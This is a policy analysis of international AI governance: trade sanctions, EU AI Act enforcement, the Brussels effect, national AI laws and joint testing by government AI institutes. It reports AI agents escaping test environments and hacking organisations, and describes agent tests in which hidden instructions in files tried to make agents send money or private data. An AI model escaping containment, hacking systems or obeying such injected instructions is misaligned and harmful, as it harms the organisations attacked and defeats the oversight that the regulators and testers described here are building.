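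Losing a trade dispute can be expensive. When the United States kept its tariffs on imported steel after World Trade Organization (WTO) panels ruled against them, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in 2003, shortly before the EU tariffs were due to begin. A developer state could use the same WTO procedure against countries that shut out its AI models.

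### Poorer countries and rival blocs

Poorer countries could lose access to AI because they lack the staff to run a regulator, even if they have no frontier developers and pose little danger. Barrett argues that penalties are fair only against free riders, not against every country that stays out. Legitimacy also matters in practice, because countries that had no say in a rule may retaliate when others enforce it.

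Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO monitor companies for countries that asked for help, give countries without frontier developers seats on its board, and share safe AI technology with them. The Montreal Protocol set a precedent by giving developing countries easier initial limits and paying their compliance costs from a fund to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Similar support for AI would need continued funding. Ho and colleagues doubt that societies without the infrastructure and training to use advanced AI would gain much from access to it.

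The other danger is that excluded countries form their own bloc. Suppose only four countries have joined in the 11-country example. Each outsider loses trade worth 4 by staying out, but joining would mean losing trade worth 6 with the other outsiders and paying the cost of joining. The trade penalties would hold a large group together, but here they keep the two groups separate. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group if necessary and expanding later, but that works only if the first members are large enough markets or can offer newcomers something besides trade.

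MARPOL lowers this risk because inspectors check each ship, so a tanker from a non-member country can enter a member's port if it has the required equipment. Its owner can comply even if its government won't. Under the IAIO proposal, a careful developer in an uncertified country would be shut out along with the careless ones. That puts more pressure on its government to adopt the standard, but also gives the developer more reason to sell to a rival bloc. Members could instead admit any model from any country that passed a common test, but they would first need a test they trusted as much as a visual check for separate ballast tanks.

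## The EU AI Act: does the first regulator set the rules for others?

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has set conditions for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. These conditions could spread abroad if companies follow them worldwide because one way of working is cheaper than two, or if other governments copy them into their own laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the first the *de facto* Brussels effect and the second the *de jure* Brussels effect. Only the second counts as adoption by a country, although the first can make adoption easier.

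### The duties and the Code

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists the dangers developers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control. Developers of very capable models must also have outside experts test them and must keep monitoring them after release, as Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

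With duties this broad, a developer has to guess what would satisfy the regulator. Independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk. A developer following it should keep an up-to-date safety framework, identify the systemic risks of its models and work out how each might come about, according to a summary in UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

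Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, while other companies have to show it some other way. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* warned that non-signatories would risk closer scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Signatories sit on a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. Barrett recommended members-only benefits like these for treaties, though the Code's members are companies.

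The list of signatories comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and ServiceNow, along with 12 others: Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Domyn, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
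| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba |

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, compared with 21 now, or 22 with xAI. But many of these companies are small and build nothing close to a frontier model, so it matters more that all the leading American developers except Meta have accepted the safety chapter.

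Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice because of legal uncertainty and requirements that it considered stricter than the Act itself, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. It is, however, one of about 190 organisations that have signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content. Chinese model developers have signed neither code. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) suggests that signing could lead China to restrict the export of their models' weights, while not signing raises their compliance costs in Europe and denies them a say in the rules.

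### The first requests for information

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes, take a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales. Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion, according to PPC Land, and 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $6.8 billion.

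The Commission had occasion to use its new powers almost immediately. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before they told the public. In late August the Commission used the powers for the first time, sending leading developers questions about security, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients.

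By October, OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be among the companies questioned. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of, how outside evaluators tested the models, and how the companies monitored their use. On 6 November it sent both companies a second set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, and which incidents had affected Europe.

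Virkkunen said the Commission asked a second round of questions because it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, even though the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission has officially only asked questions so far, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, from unnamed sources, that it plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly by January 2027.

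Any such case will have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes models still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened at Hugging Face. That reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but would give it little power over the precautions that might have prevented one. Bloomberg's sources described another option, treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

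### A forecast from 2022

Two years before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of it would spread both de facto and de jure. They worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal, whose main duties fell on "high-risk" uses such as medical devices and hiring software, which the Commission put at 5–15% of the European AI market. Unlike the final law, the proposal had no special rules for the large models underlying these uses. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that legislators might add some, so their forecast about frontier models was conditional on such rules being added.

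In Siegmann and Anderljung's account, a company first decides whether to stay in Europe under the new rules and, if it stays, whether to sell its European version elsewhere too. The first decision depends mainly on market size. Nobody had good figures, so Siegmann and Anderljung compared several rough ones. Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2021, or 20%. Estimates based on its shares of the software market and of world output were 22% and 15%. They concluded that the EU accounted for at least 15% of the market.

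With that share, a developer that left Europe would give up 15% of its sales every year, while the largest possible fine is 3% of worldwide sales, or a fifth of its European sales. But a developer with a profit margin below 20% in Europe would lose more from one maximum fine than it makes there in a year.

The leading developers have stayed in the EU market so far. OpenAI described signing the Code as a way to expand in the region. Google also signed but warned, The Decoder reported, that the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe. The structure of the industry also helps EU rules spread. Siegmann and Anderljung write that Europe's rules on chemicals spread widely because chemical companies sell worldwide, while its rules on metals did not because metal producers are mostly regional. Frontier AI developers are much more like chemical companies in this respect.

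Their forecast also assumed that European customers would not readily switch products when the rules raised costs. That assumption looks less safe than it did in 2022. Huxiu describes European firms moving some of their work to Chinese models with published weights, which are cheaper and run on a firm's own computers. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, and an Estonian company, Floxy, cut its costs by about 92% after moving to a DeepSeek model. The Act can still apply to the developers of such models, but none has signed the Code, and the AI Office would find it hard to withdraw a file that thousands of companies have already downloaded.

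### Writing rules and checking them

Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU's regulatory capacity highly. A regulator with enough expertise writes rules that cost less to follow, and foreign customers may come to see compliance as a sign of quality. They added that enforcement has to be competent, because companies could otherwise ignore the rules even inside Europe and would have no compliant practices to extend to other countries.

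The EU has been better at drafting rules than at checking compliance. Almost every leading Western developer was willing to sign its Code, and its scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. But an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. The letter's organisers, who include The Future Society and Pour Demain, want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including how much computing power a developer used and what its tests found. They campaign for stricter enforcement, but Virkkunen's remark about learning from the press supports their case.

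### One version of a model or two

For a company that stays in Europe, Siegmann and Anderljung's second decision comes down to a comparison of costs. Simplified, the company sells its European version everywhere when

*D* + *F* > *L* + *V*

*D* is the cost of developing and maintaining two versions, and *F* is the fixed cost of making the second version meet other countries' rules. *L* is the revenue lost abroad because some customers like the European version less, and *V* is the extra running cost of complying abroad.

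Suppose a European rule forces a developer to change how it trains a model. A second training run might cost $500 million, while applying the European standard abroad might cost $100 million in lost sales and running costs, so the developer would train one model to that standard. Siegmann and Anderljung call this case early forking, because two separate products would have to diverge early in development. If the rule only requires a filter on certain answers, switching the filter off outside Europe might cost $1 million and save $20 million in sales, so the developer would run two versions.

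Some of the Act's duties fall on each side of this line. The table applies that reasoning to four of these duties. Its entries are inferences, since nobody has published the costs.

| Duty | Can a developer meet it for Europe alone? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, if everyone uses the same model | Users everywhere benefit from what the tests find |
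| Protect the model from theft | No, because a thief can strike wherever a copy is stored | Security improves for all copies |
| Reduce risks through filters and limits on access | Yes, by the user's location | Depends on the developer |
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Yes | None, unless other governments also require reports |

A de facto effect is therefore most likely for the parts of the Act that matter most to safety. Siegmann and Anderljung add that such an effect requires European rules to be stricter than other jurisdictions' in at least some respects. The duty to evaluate models met this condition in 2024, when no other jurisdiction had one, but even a strict rule changes little if companies already do what it requires. Paskov and colleagues found that year, before the Code existed, that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already based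 on evaluations. The Code largely formalized what these companies were already doing and made it harder for them to stop.

There is little evidence that the Code has changed what AI companies do worldwide. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work lined up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). OpenAI may have changed its practices to fit the Code, or the Code may have drawn on practices OpenAI already had. OpenAI applied its own thresholds when it held back parts of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its main policy in February 2026, seven months after the Code's safety chapter set out what Europe expected. Anthropic may address cyber risk in other documents, but its main policy did not move towards Europe's list of dangers.

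Developers can also exclude Europe from a release. Meta's licences for the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that handle images denied usage rights to individuals and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed uncertain European regulation, and the dispute at the time was mainly about personal data, so the exclusion can't be attributed to the AI Act. But it shows how easily a developer can treat Europe separately, since Meta only had to add a paragraph to a licence.

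After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, 58% of popular websites offered Americans the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, according to a study that Siegmann and Anderljung cite. Researchers could count those rights by visiting the websites. To measure the EU's influence abroad on frontier AI, they would need to find a safeguard that developers introduced worldwide after the Code, and check whether developers that had not signed introduced it more slowly. Because there are so few developers, that comparison would depend heavily on Meta.

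### First to legislate, slower to apply

An early rule has an advantage because governments looking for a model find only one. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the AI Act's most important effect might be to give the first detailed account of what a responsible developer must do. They expected this account to come from the conformity assessments for high-risk systems, in which a company shows that its product meets the requirements before selling it.

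The Act's high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but on 29 June the Council of the EU gave final approval to a revised timetable, as Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports. For example, certain organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver such standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without them, a manufacturer knows that its system must be accurate and robust but has no agreed test for either. The Code filled the same gap for frontier models in less than a year, because a small group of experts could write it without the agreement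 of every national standards body. It lacks the authority of a full standard, but it was ready when enforcement began.

Europe therefore had the first legal text but no working system for high-risk uses. A government that wanted to copy its conformity assessments in 2026 could have copied the legal articles but would have had to write most of the tests itself.

### What other governments took from the text

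Since the EU proposed its Act, several countries have passed or drafted general AI laws. Four examples show how varied the response has been.

| Country | Close to the EU text | Changed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Heavier duties for "high-impact" systems; safety duties for models above a computing threshold; foreign companies must appoint a local representative | No list of banned uses; a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's; fines of at most 30 million won, about $20,000 |
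| Japan: AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Little beyond broad aims | No risk classes and no fines; asks companies to cooperate |
| Vietnam: AI law, in force since March 2026 | Sorts systems by risk and requires conformity assessment for high-risk ones | Puts much more weight on state support for domestic AI |
| Brazil: bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Bans some uses, adds duties for high-risk systems and ties fines to turnover | Adds rules on paying creators whose work trains AI |

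Brazil's bill follows the structure of the EU law most closely, while Japan rejected almost all of it. South Korea's law comes closest to the EU's duties on frontier developers, but its maximum fine is too small to matter to the companies it covers.

Similar laws are not necessarily copies of each other. A government worried about unsafe technology will probably set stricter rules for more dangerous uses, as regulators of medicines and aircraft did long before the AI Act. A shared unusual detail is better evidence of borrowing. South Korea's law has a computing threshold, as the AI Act does, but uses the same number as the American executive order on AI of October 2023. Its drafters could have taken the idea from the EU and the number from the United States, or both from the United States.

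In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 national AI strategies, which set out what a government intends to do about AI and are usually not binding. Nearly all supported research (71) and the ethical use of AI (68). The strategies differed much more over human rights, public participation, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence" because governments use similar high-level language but make different specific choices.

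The dates are another reason not to give the AI Act much credit for the similarities. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 national strategies by the end of 2025, and 49 of them had appeared by the end of 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act. Earlier EU documents may have influenced some of these, but Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments can also reach the same answer independently at about the same time. To show convergence, a researcher has to establish that countries started from different positions and moved towards a common one, and showing copying also requires evidence of contact between the governments.

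Member states' strategies matched the EU's on regulation and economic priorities but diverged on human-centred values, even though the EU has authority over its members. If the EU's strategy only partly shapes its own members' plans, it probably has even less influence on distant countries.

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels through which other countries may adopt a European law, which help explain the uneven record. In one, governments copy a text because they think it is good, which is the most likely explanation for Brazil. In another, the EU promotes its approach through bodies such as ISO. In a third, companies that already comply with European rules lobby for the same rules at home, so that their local rivals face them too. Such lobbying is common for American rules, but when they wrote, it had been demonstrated for only one European scheme, on environmental management.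 OpenAI has lobbied for common frontier standards, but it wants the United States to lead them.

The fourth channel is conditionality, in which the EU offers something to countries with similar laws. Under the GDPR, personal data can flow freely from the EU to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Siegmann and Anderljung judged this channel implausible for AI because the proposed Act made no comparable offer. A country that now copies the Act's duties on frontier developers has no assurance that the AI Office will share its findings or accept those of another regulator. In the threshold model, *b* is therefore small, and a government has to justify the law mainly by its stand-alone benefit. In accounting, by contrast, adopting the same standards as the EU immediately made the accounts of a country's companies easier for Europeans to read.

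The EU could raise *b* without changing the duties if it accepted evaluations from regulators that used an agreed method. The South Korean government, for example, would then have a reason to keep its method close to Europe's.

A country may copy an EU law faithfully and still see little change. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but Siegmann and Anderljung report that the directive led to few significant court cases even in Europe.

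### Who gains from going first

The AI Office has gained experience that few other regulators have. It receives incident reports by law, has compared the answers of several leading developers, and is finding out which questions they can't answer. The EU also has a tested text to bring to negotiations. It is now pressing for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, and hopes that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will help. Its early start has not yet persuaded the Trump administration, which accuses the EU of using technology laws against American companies.

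Because the EU legislated first, it had to guess what rules it would need. In 2021 the Commission organised its proposal around the uses of AI, and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models before the law was finished. They then wrote an exemption for research, and within weeks of gaining its powers the Commission faced incidents that began inside research tests. A country that legislates in 2027 can read about both problems and avoid them without going through them itself. The incidents also affected every government, so Europe's advantage in understanding them may not last long.

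The case that European companies gained is weaker. In 2025 Mistral, ASML and Airbus were among the companies that asked for a two-year delay. The Commission refused, but a year later the EU's legislators postponed the high-risk duties. Companies that had prepared for the original August 2026 deadline had spent money early for no benefit.

Compliance also costs small companies relatively more, because a safety framework takes much the same work whether a developer has a million customers or a billion. Google can spread that cost over far more sales worldwide than Mistral can. But a European developer has to satisfy only one set of rules at home instead of 27, and it may sell more easily abroad if foreign customers come to trust European certification. The organisers of the open letter claim that full enforcement would benefit European companies, but no one has yet measured the costs or the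 gains. The ISO 9000 record suggests that an early start can help companies when foreign buyers ask for the certificate, but nobody is known to be asking for proof that a model complies with Europe's Code.

People elsewhere who use the same frontier models share much of the safety that EU citizens gain from testing them. Europeans also have a regulator that can demand an explanation, or withdraw a model, when a system causes harm in their countries. How useful this is depends on whether the AI Office can find out what happened before the press reports it. Europeans also face some disadvantages of their own, such as products that companies decide not to offer them. The Act's protections for high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026, will not yet cover a job applicant in Lyon whom an automated system rejects in early 2027.

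## The network of government AI institutes: shared testing and unequal access

The EU's AI Office can legally require developers to provide information. Most other governments have to ask the developer for access if they want to examine a frontier model, and several have set up technical institutes to carry out these examinations. Nine countries and the EU now cooperate through an International Network. They hope that if their institutes test models in the same way, they can compare results and divide the work.

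### Ten members and a new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a statement on AI safety science that governments signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed it but did not become members, and Kenya took the last initial place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a research centre in Washington. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). The founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France takes part both in its own right and through the EU.

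The network's membership had not changed by the time it met in Seoul in 2026, judging by the list that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The unchanged membership isn't evidence against a network effect, because membership depends on whom the existing members admit as well as on who wants to join.

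In December 2025 the network of government AI institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts that the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dropping the word from the network's name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, though neither government has given that as the reason.

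The network's work has also moved away from safety and towards measurement. The founding statement referred to understanding the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to reduce them. The first guidance under the new name, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments by human experts, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI relied partly on expert-led attacks and a test of refusals to assess GPT-6 Astra, so the guidance would not have covered some of the most important evidence. The members plan to work on agents next.

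### Money, staff and access

In 2024, CSIS found that most members had budgets of around $10 million a year. The more established institutes employed 20 to 30 people, mostly technical experts, and the EU expected to have about 50 in its AI safety unit. Canada had promised C$50 million, about US$36 million, without saying over how many years. Australia and Kenya had not said whether they would create an institute.

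Britain was well ahead in funding, with about £50 million ($65 million). Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* now puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million.

Access to models before release is even less equal. The American institute's director told CSIS in 2024 that all the leading developers had agreed to work with the institute on testing. Britain's institute has similar voluntary arrangements. The EU has legal powers, but these are weakest while a model is still in development. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) points out that the British and American institutes can therefore largely determine what the rest of the network learns about new models.

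### What a shared test is supposed to add

Suppose the South Korean institute gives a model 60% on a safety test and the French institute gives it 80%. If each designed its own test, the gap could come from the languages, the questions or the marking. They would learn more about the model from the gap if they used the same method, and each additional institute that adopted the method would add a result the others could compare with their own. Each would also bring people who speak another language and know which requests are dangerous in their country.

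Developers should benefit too. CSIS warns that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions could be prohibitively expensive. With a common measure, each government could still decide how high a score to require. Thurnherr adds that agreement on standards would give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest ones.

These savings are mostly hypothetical so far, because they depend on tests being required, and the EU's office was the only member with a regulatory role in 2024. Many of the other benefits are also available to outsiders. Singapore's institute has published test questions through Moonshot, its free testing software, and the network wrote its guidance for evaluators everywhere. Like Britain's Inspect software, these resources lower the cost of adoption but don't increase *b*, the value of matching partners.

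### Testing chatbots in ten languages

Every member except the United States took part in a joint test of chatbots in 2025. Singapore's institute put the same questions to two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A third AI model judged the answers, then human evaluators judged them too, and the humans' judgment was final.

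They found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The results are anonymous, so it isn't clear which model did better. Scores in other languages were generally a little lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

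The AI judge disagreed with the human evaluators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. If all the Japanese disagreements had gone in the same direction, relying on the AI judge alone would have changed the score by 19 points, more than the usual gap between English and other languages. Many disagreements involved answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The AI judge accepted an answer that explained what the test would need, because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human evaluator rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

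Human judgements also depend on where the evaluators are. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so under Canadian law. An institute in Hong Kong could have scored the same answers differently.

### Testing agents

The same nine members then tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Britain led the work on cyberattacks and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in Singapore's part. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to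 a stranger. The rest were harmless but easy to get wrong, such as posting tweets from a file when one included a password.

| | Chatbot test | Agent test: fraud and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One larger model with closed weights and one smaller model with published weights, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Full test per language | 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
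| Average score | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between AI judges and humans | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

Some of the agents' low scores reflect failures on harmless tasks rather than dangerous behaviour. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or could not get the tools to work. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures, some of them caused by faults in the test's own tools or translations.

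With only 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, if the tasks are treated as a random sample. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and they put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

Small differences in marking can have a similar effect. Evaluators could mark a task as "not applicable" when they couldn't tell whether the agent had behaved safely, and some used this option more readily than others. Suppose an agent passes 70 tasks and fails 66, and evaluators mark the other 20 as not applicable. Its pass rate is 45% if the total includes all 156 tasks, as in this test, but 51% without those 20. Evaluators also disagreed about what counted as harm, such as whether it is safe for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

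South Korea's institute varied the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, across 11 levels with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in safety. It also found that larger models generally scored higher, with one exception in the fraud tasks that may have been due to mistakes by the AI judge. France's institute rewrote the judge's instructions because the original version asked it to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew.

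Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since run a follow-up on agents that leak data in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. A joint exercise can lead to further cooperation in this way, although both countries were already members of the network.

### From comparable results to mutual recognition

The joint exercises were meant to improve methods, not to decide whether a model was safe to release. Mutual recognition would require that a second institute be able to repeat the first institute's result, that both governments agree on what the result meant, and that the second institute accept it in place of its own test.

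The network has made some progress on repeating results. Australia and Japan reran parts of the chatbot test on slightly different computing set-ups, and the network's guidance recommends that institutes always use the same scoring rules when they compare models. The guidance is more flexible about prompts because a prompt that works badly on one model may hide what that model can do, even though identical prompts make a comparison simpler. Two careful institutes could therefore follow the guidance, choose different prompts and reach different scores.

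There is less agreement on what the results mean, and the guidance does not cover how to interpret them. At a meeting in San Diego, described in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, participants agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and report their uncertainty. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report should be, or whether every test should be based on an explicit account of how the measured ability could cause harm. Without that account, a government can't easily decide which score would be low enough to approve a model.

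No government appears to accept another's test of a frontier model in place of its own. The network's public aims, comparability and shared good practice, are much more modest. Most members don't require such a test by law, so a foreign result would have little to replace. That could change if several members made the same test compulsory, because developers would then have a strong reason to ask governments to recognize each other's results.

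CSIS suggests a less formal route, in which AI institutes could rate models much as a US government agency rates cars. The agency crash-tests cars and awards them up to five stars, and manufacturers advertise good results. Foreign buyers could rely on a model's rating even if their own governments had never recognised it, as they did with ISO 9000 certificates. This would again work mainly for the kinds of safety that customers want for themselves.

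### Who should write the standards, and what they should share

Fort compared three groups of standard-writers. One, the like-minded group, would consist of the EU and the ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration. She thought this group was best suited to setting test methods and safety thresholds. Most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to take on this role. They could later submit their standards to ISO and IEC.

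Fort's second option was an agreement between the United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories. She rated it high on expertise and medium on speed and legitimacy, and suggested starting with plans for responding to incidents, which could build trust. The main obstacle was American suspicion of China's role in standard-setting. The third option was for the institutes to advise their national delegations to the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, which had 39 participating members in 2024. This approach would suit shared terminology and technical interfaces, where broad participation matters more than speed.

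The actual network most resembles the Seoul group, with Kenya in place of Germany and Italy. Fort hoped that standards from such a group would spread to other countries through the institutes' reputation, especially if the group's members made them binding. The network has so far published only voluntary guidance, so there has been little chance to see whether she was right.

The institutes also have to decide how much of their knowledge to share. Thurnherr argues that sharing more would reduce duplicated work, let smaller institutes contribute sooner, and help Britain and the United States gain trust by showing that they took risks to other countries seriously. But developers might stop cooperating if their secrets leaked, and a method that gets a model to reveal a dangerous ability could also help someone misuse that ability. Sharing even harmless methods carries a risk, since institutes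 that all use one method could all miss the same problem.

She would therefore treat different kinds of information differently:

- Share by default: evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents.
- Decide case by case: detailed test methods, and the results of pre-release tests once the model is out.
- Withhold from the network by default: access to unreleased models, and test results from before release. An institute might still share these with a trusted ally.

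This is a reasonable way to limit leaks, but it seriously hinders mutual recognition. A government that wanted to rely on a foreign test before a model reached its citizens would need the results that Thurnherr would withhold. Canada's institute has taken a similar position, which UK AISI summarises as being open about a test's purpose and method while keeping dangerous data and successful jailbreaks secret. A foreign regulator could check how such a test was designed, but not repeat it in full.

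### Britain's dispute with Washington

Events in September 2026 showed how much Britain's access to new models depended on the United States. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

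A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. On Sunday 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. CNA, which carried a Reuters story about this, noted that spokespersons for Trump and the two companies had not immediately responded. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain would keep its access. These claims have different levels of support:

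| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, but tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete, in a letter to Parliament |
| Washington asked for new models to go through American review first | An unnamed British official and an unnamed American one |
| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico's report |
| Washington reversed the request | The Telegraph's report |
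| AISI will be able to test the latest models before release | Narayan, speaking publicly |

Press accounts differed on how far the request went. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, cited reports that AISI would get no access to the new models, while the other accounts describe a delay. The American official told Politico that the White House reviewed every new frontier model first because the developers were American companies. If so, AISI could have tested Astra after an American review, and the dispute may have been mainly about who went first. It is also unclear whether the request kept AISI from getting Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to certain American organisations, and the United States had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year.

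Even on the mildest reading, AISI's money, skills and good relations with developers did not guarantee it access. Narayan seemed to accept this. According to NDTV Profit, he was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

This weakens the case for building an expensive institute in a country without frontier developers. In the threshold model, the stand-alone benefit *a* is lower if another government can cut off access to the models the institute was set up to test. The network can develop methods without American help, as both joint exercises showed, but it can't test an unreleased American model unless the developer and, in practice, the US government allow it.

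A legal right to test would give a government more bargaining power, though not complete independence. The EU can take a model off its market if the developer refuses to cooperate, but a developer that keeps a model inside the United States has no European sales of that model to lose.

### Why most countries are outside

The usual institute budget of $10 million a year is affordable for a rich country but a large expense for a poor one. Hiring may be even harder than funding, because the institutes compete with AI developers for the same few specialists. Some institutes have opened offices in San Francisco to recruit them.

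Checking results in another language is much cheaper than running an institute. In the agent test, evaluators had 312 records to read in each language, 156 from each of the two models, which would take 52 hours at ten minutes a record. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks and its knowledge of Kiswahili, although it had no institute when the network launched. A country with a few trained evaluators could do something similar. It would still depend on a larger institute to design the test, run the models and analyse the results, as the others depended on Singapore.

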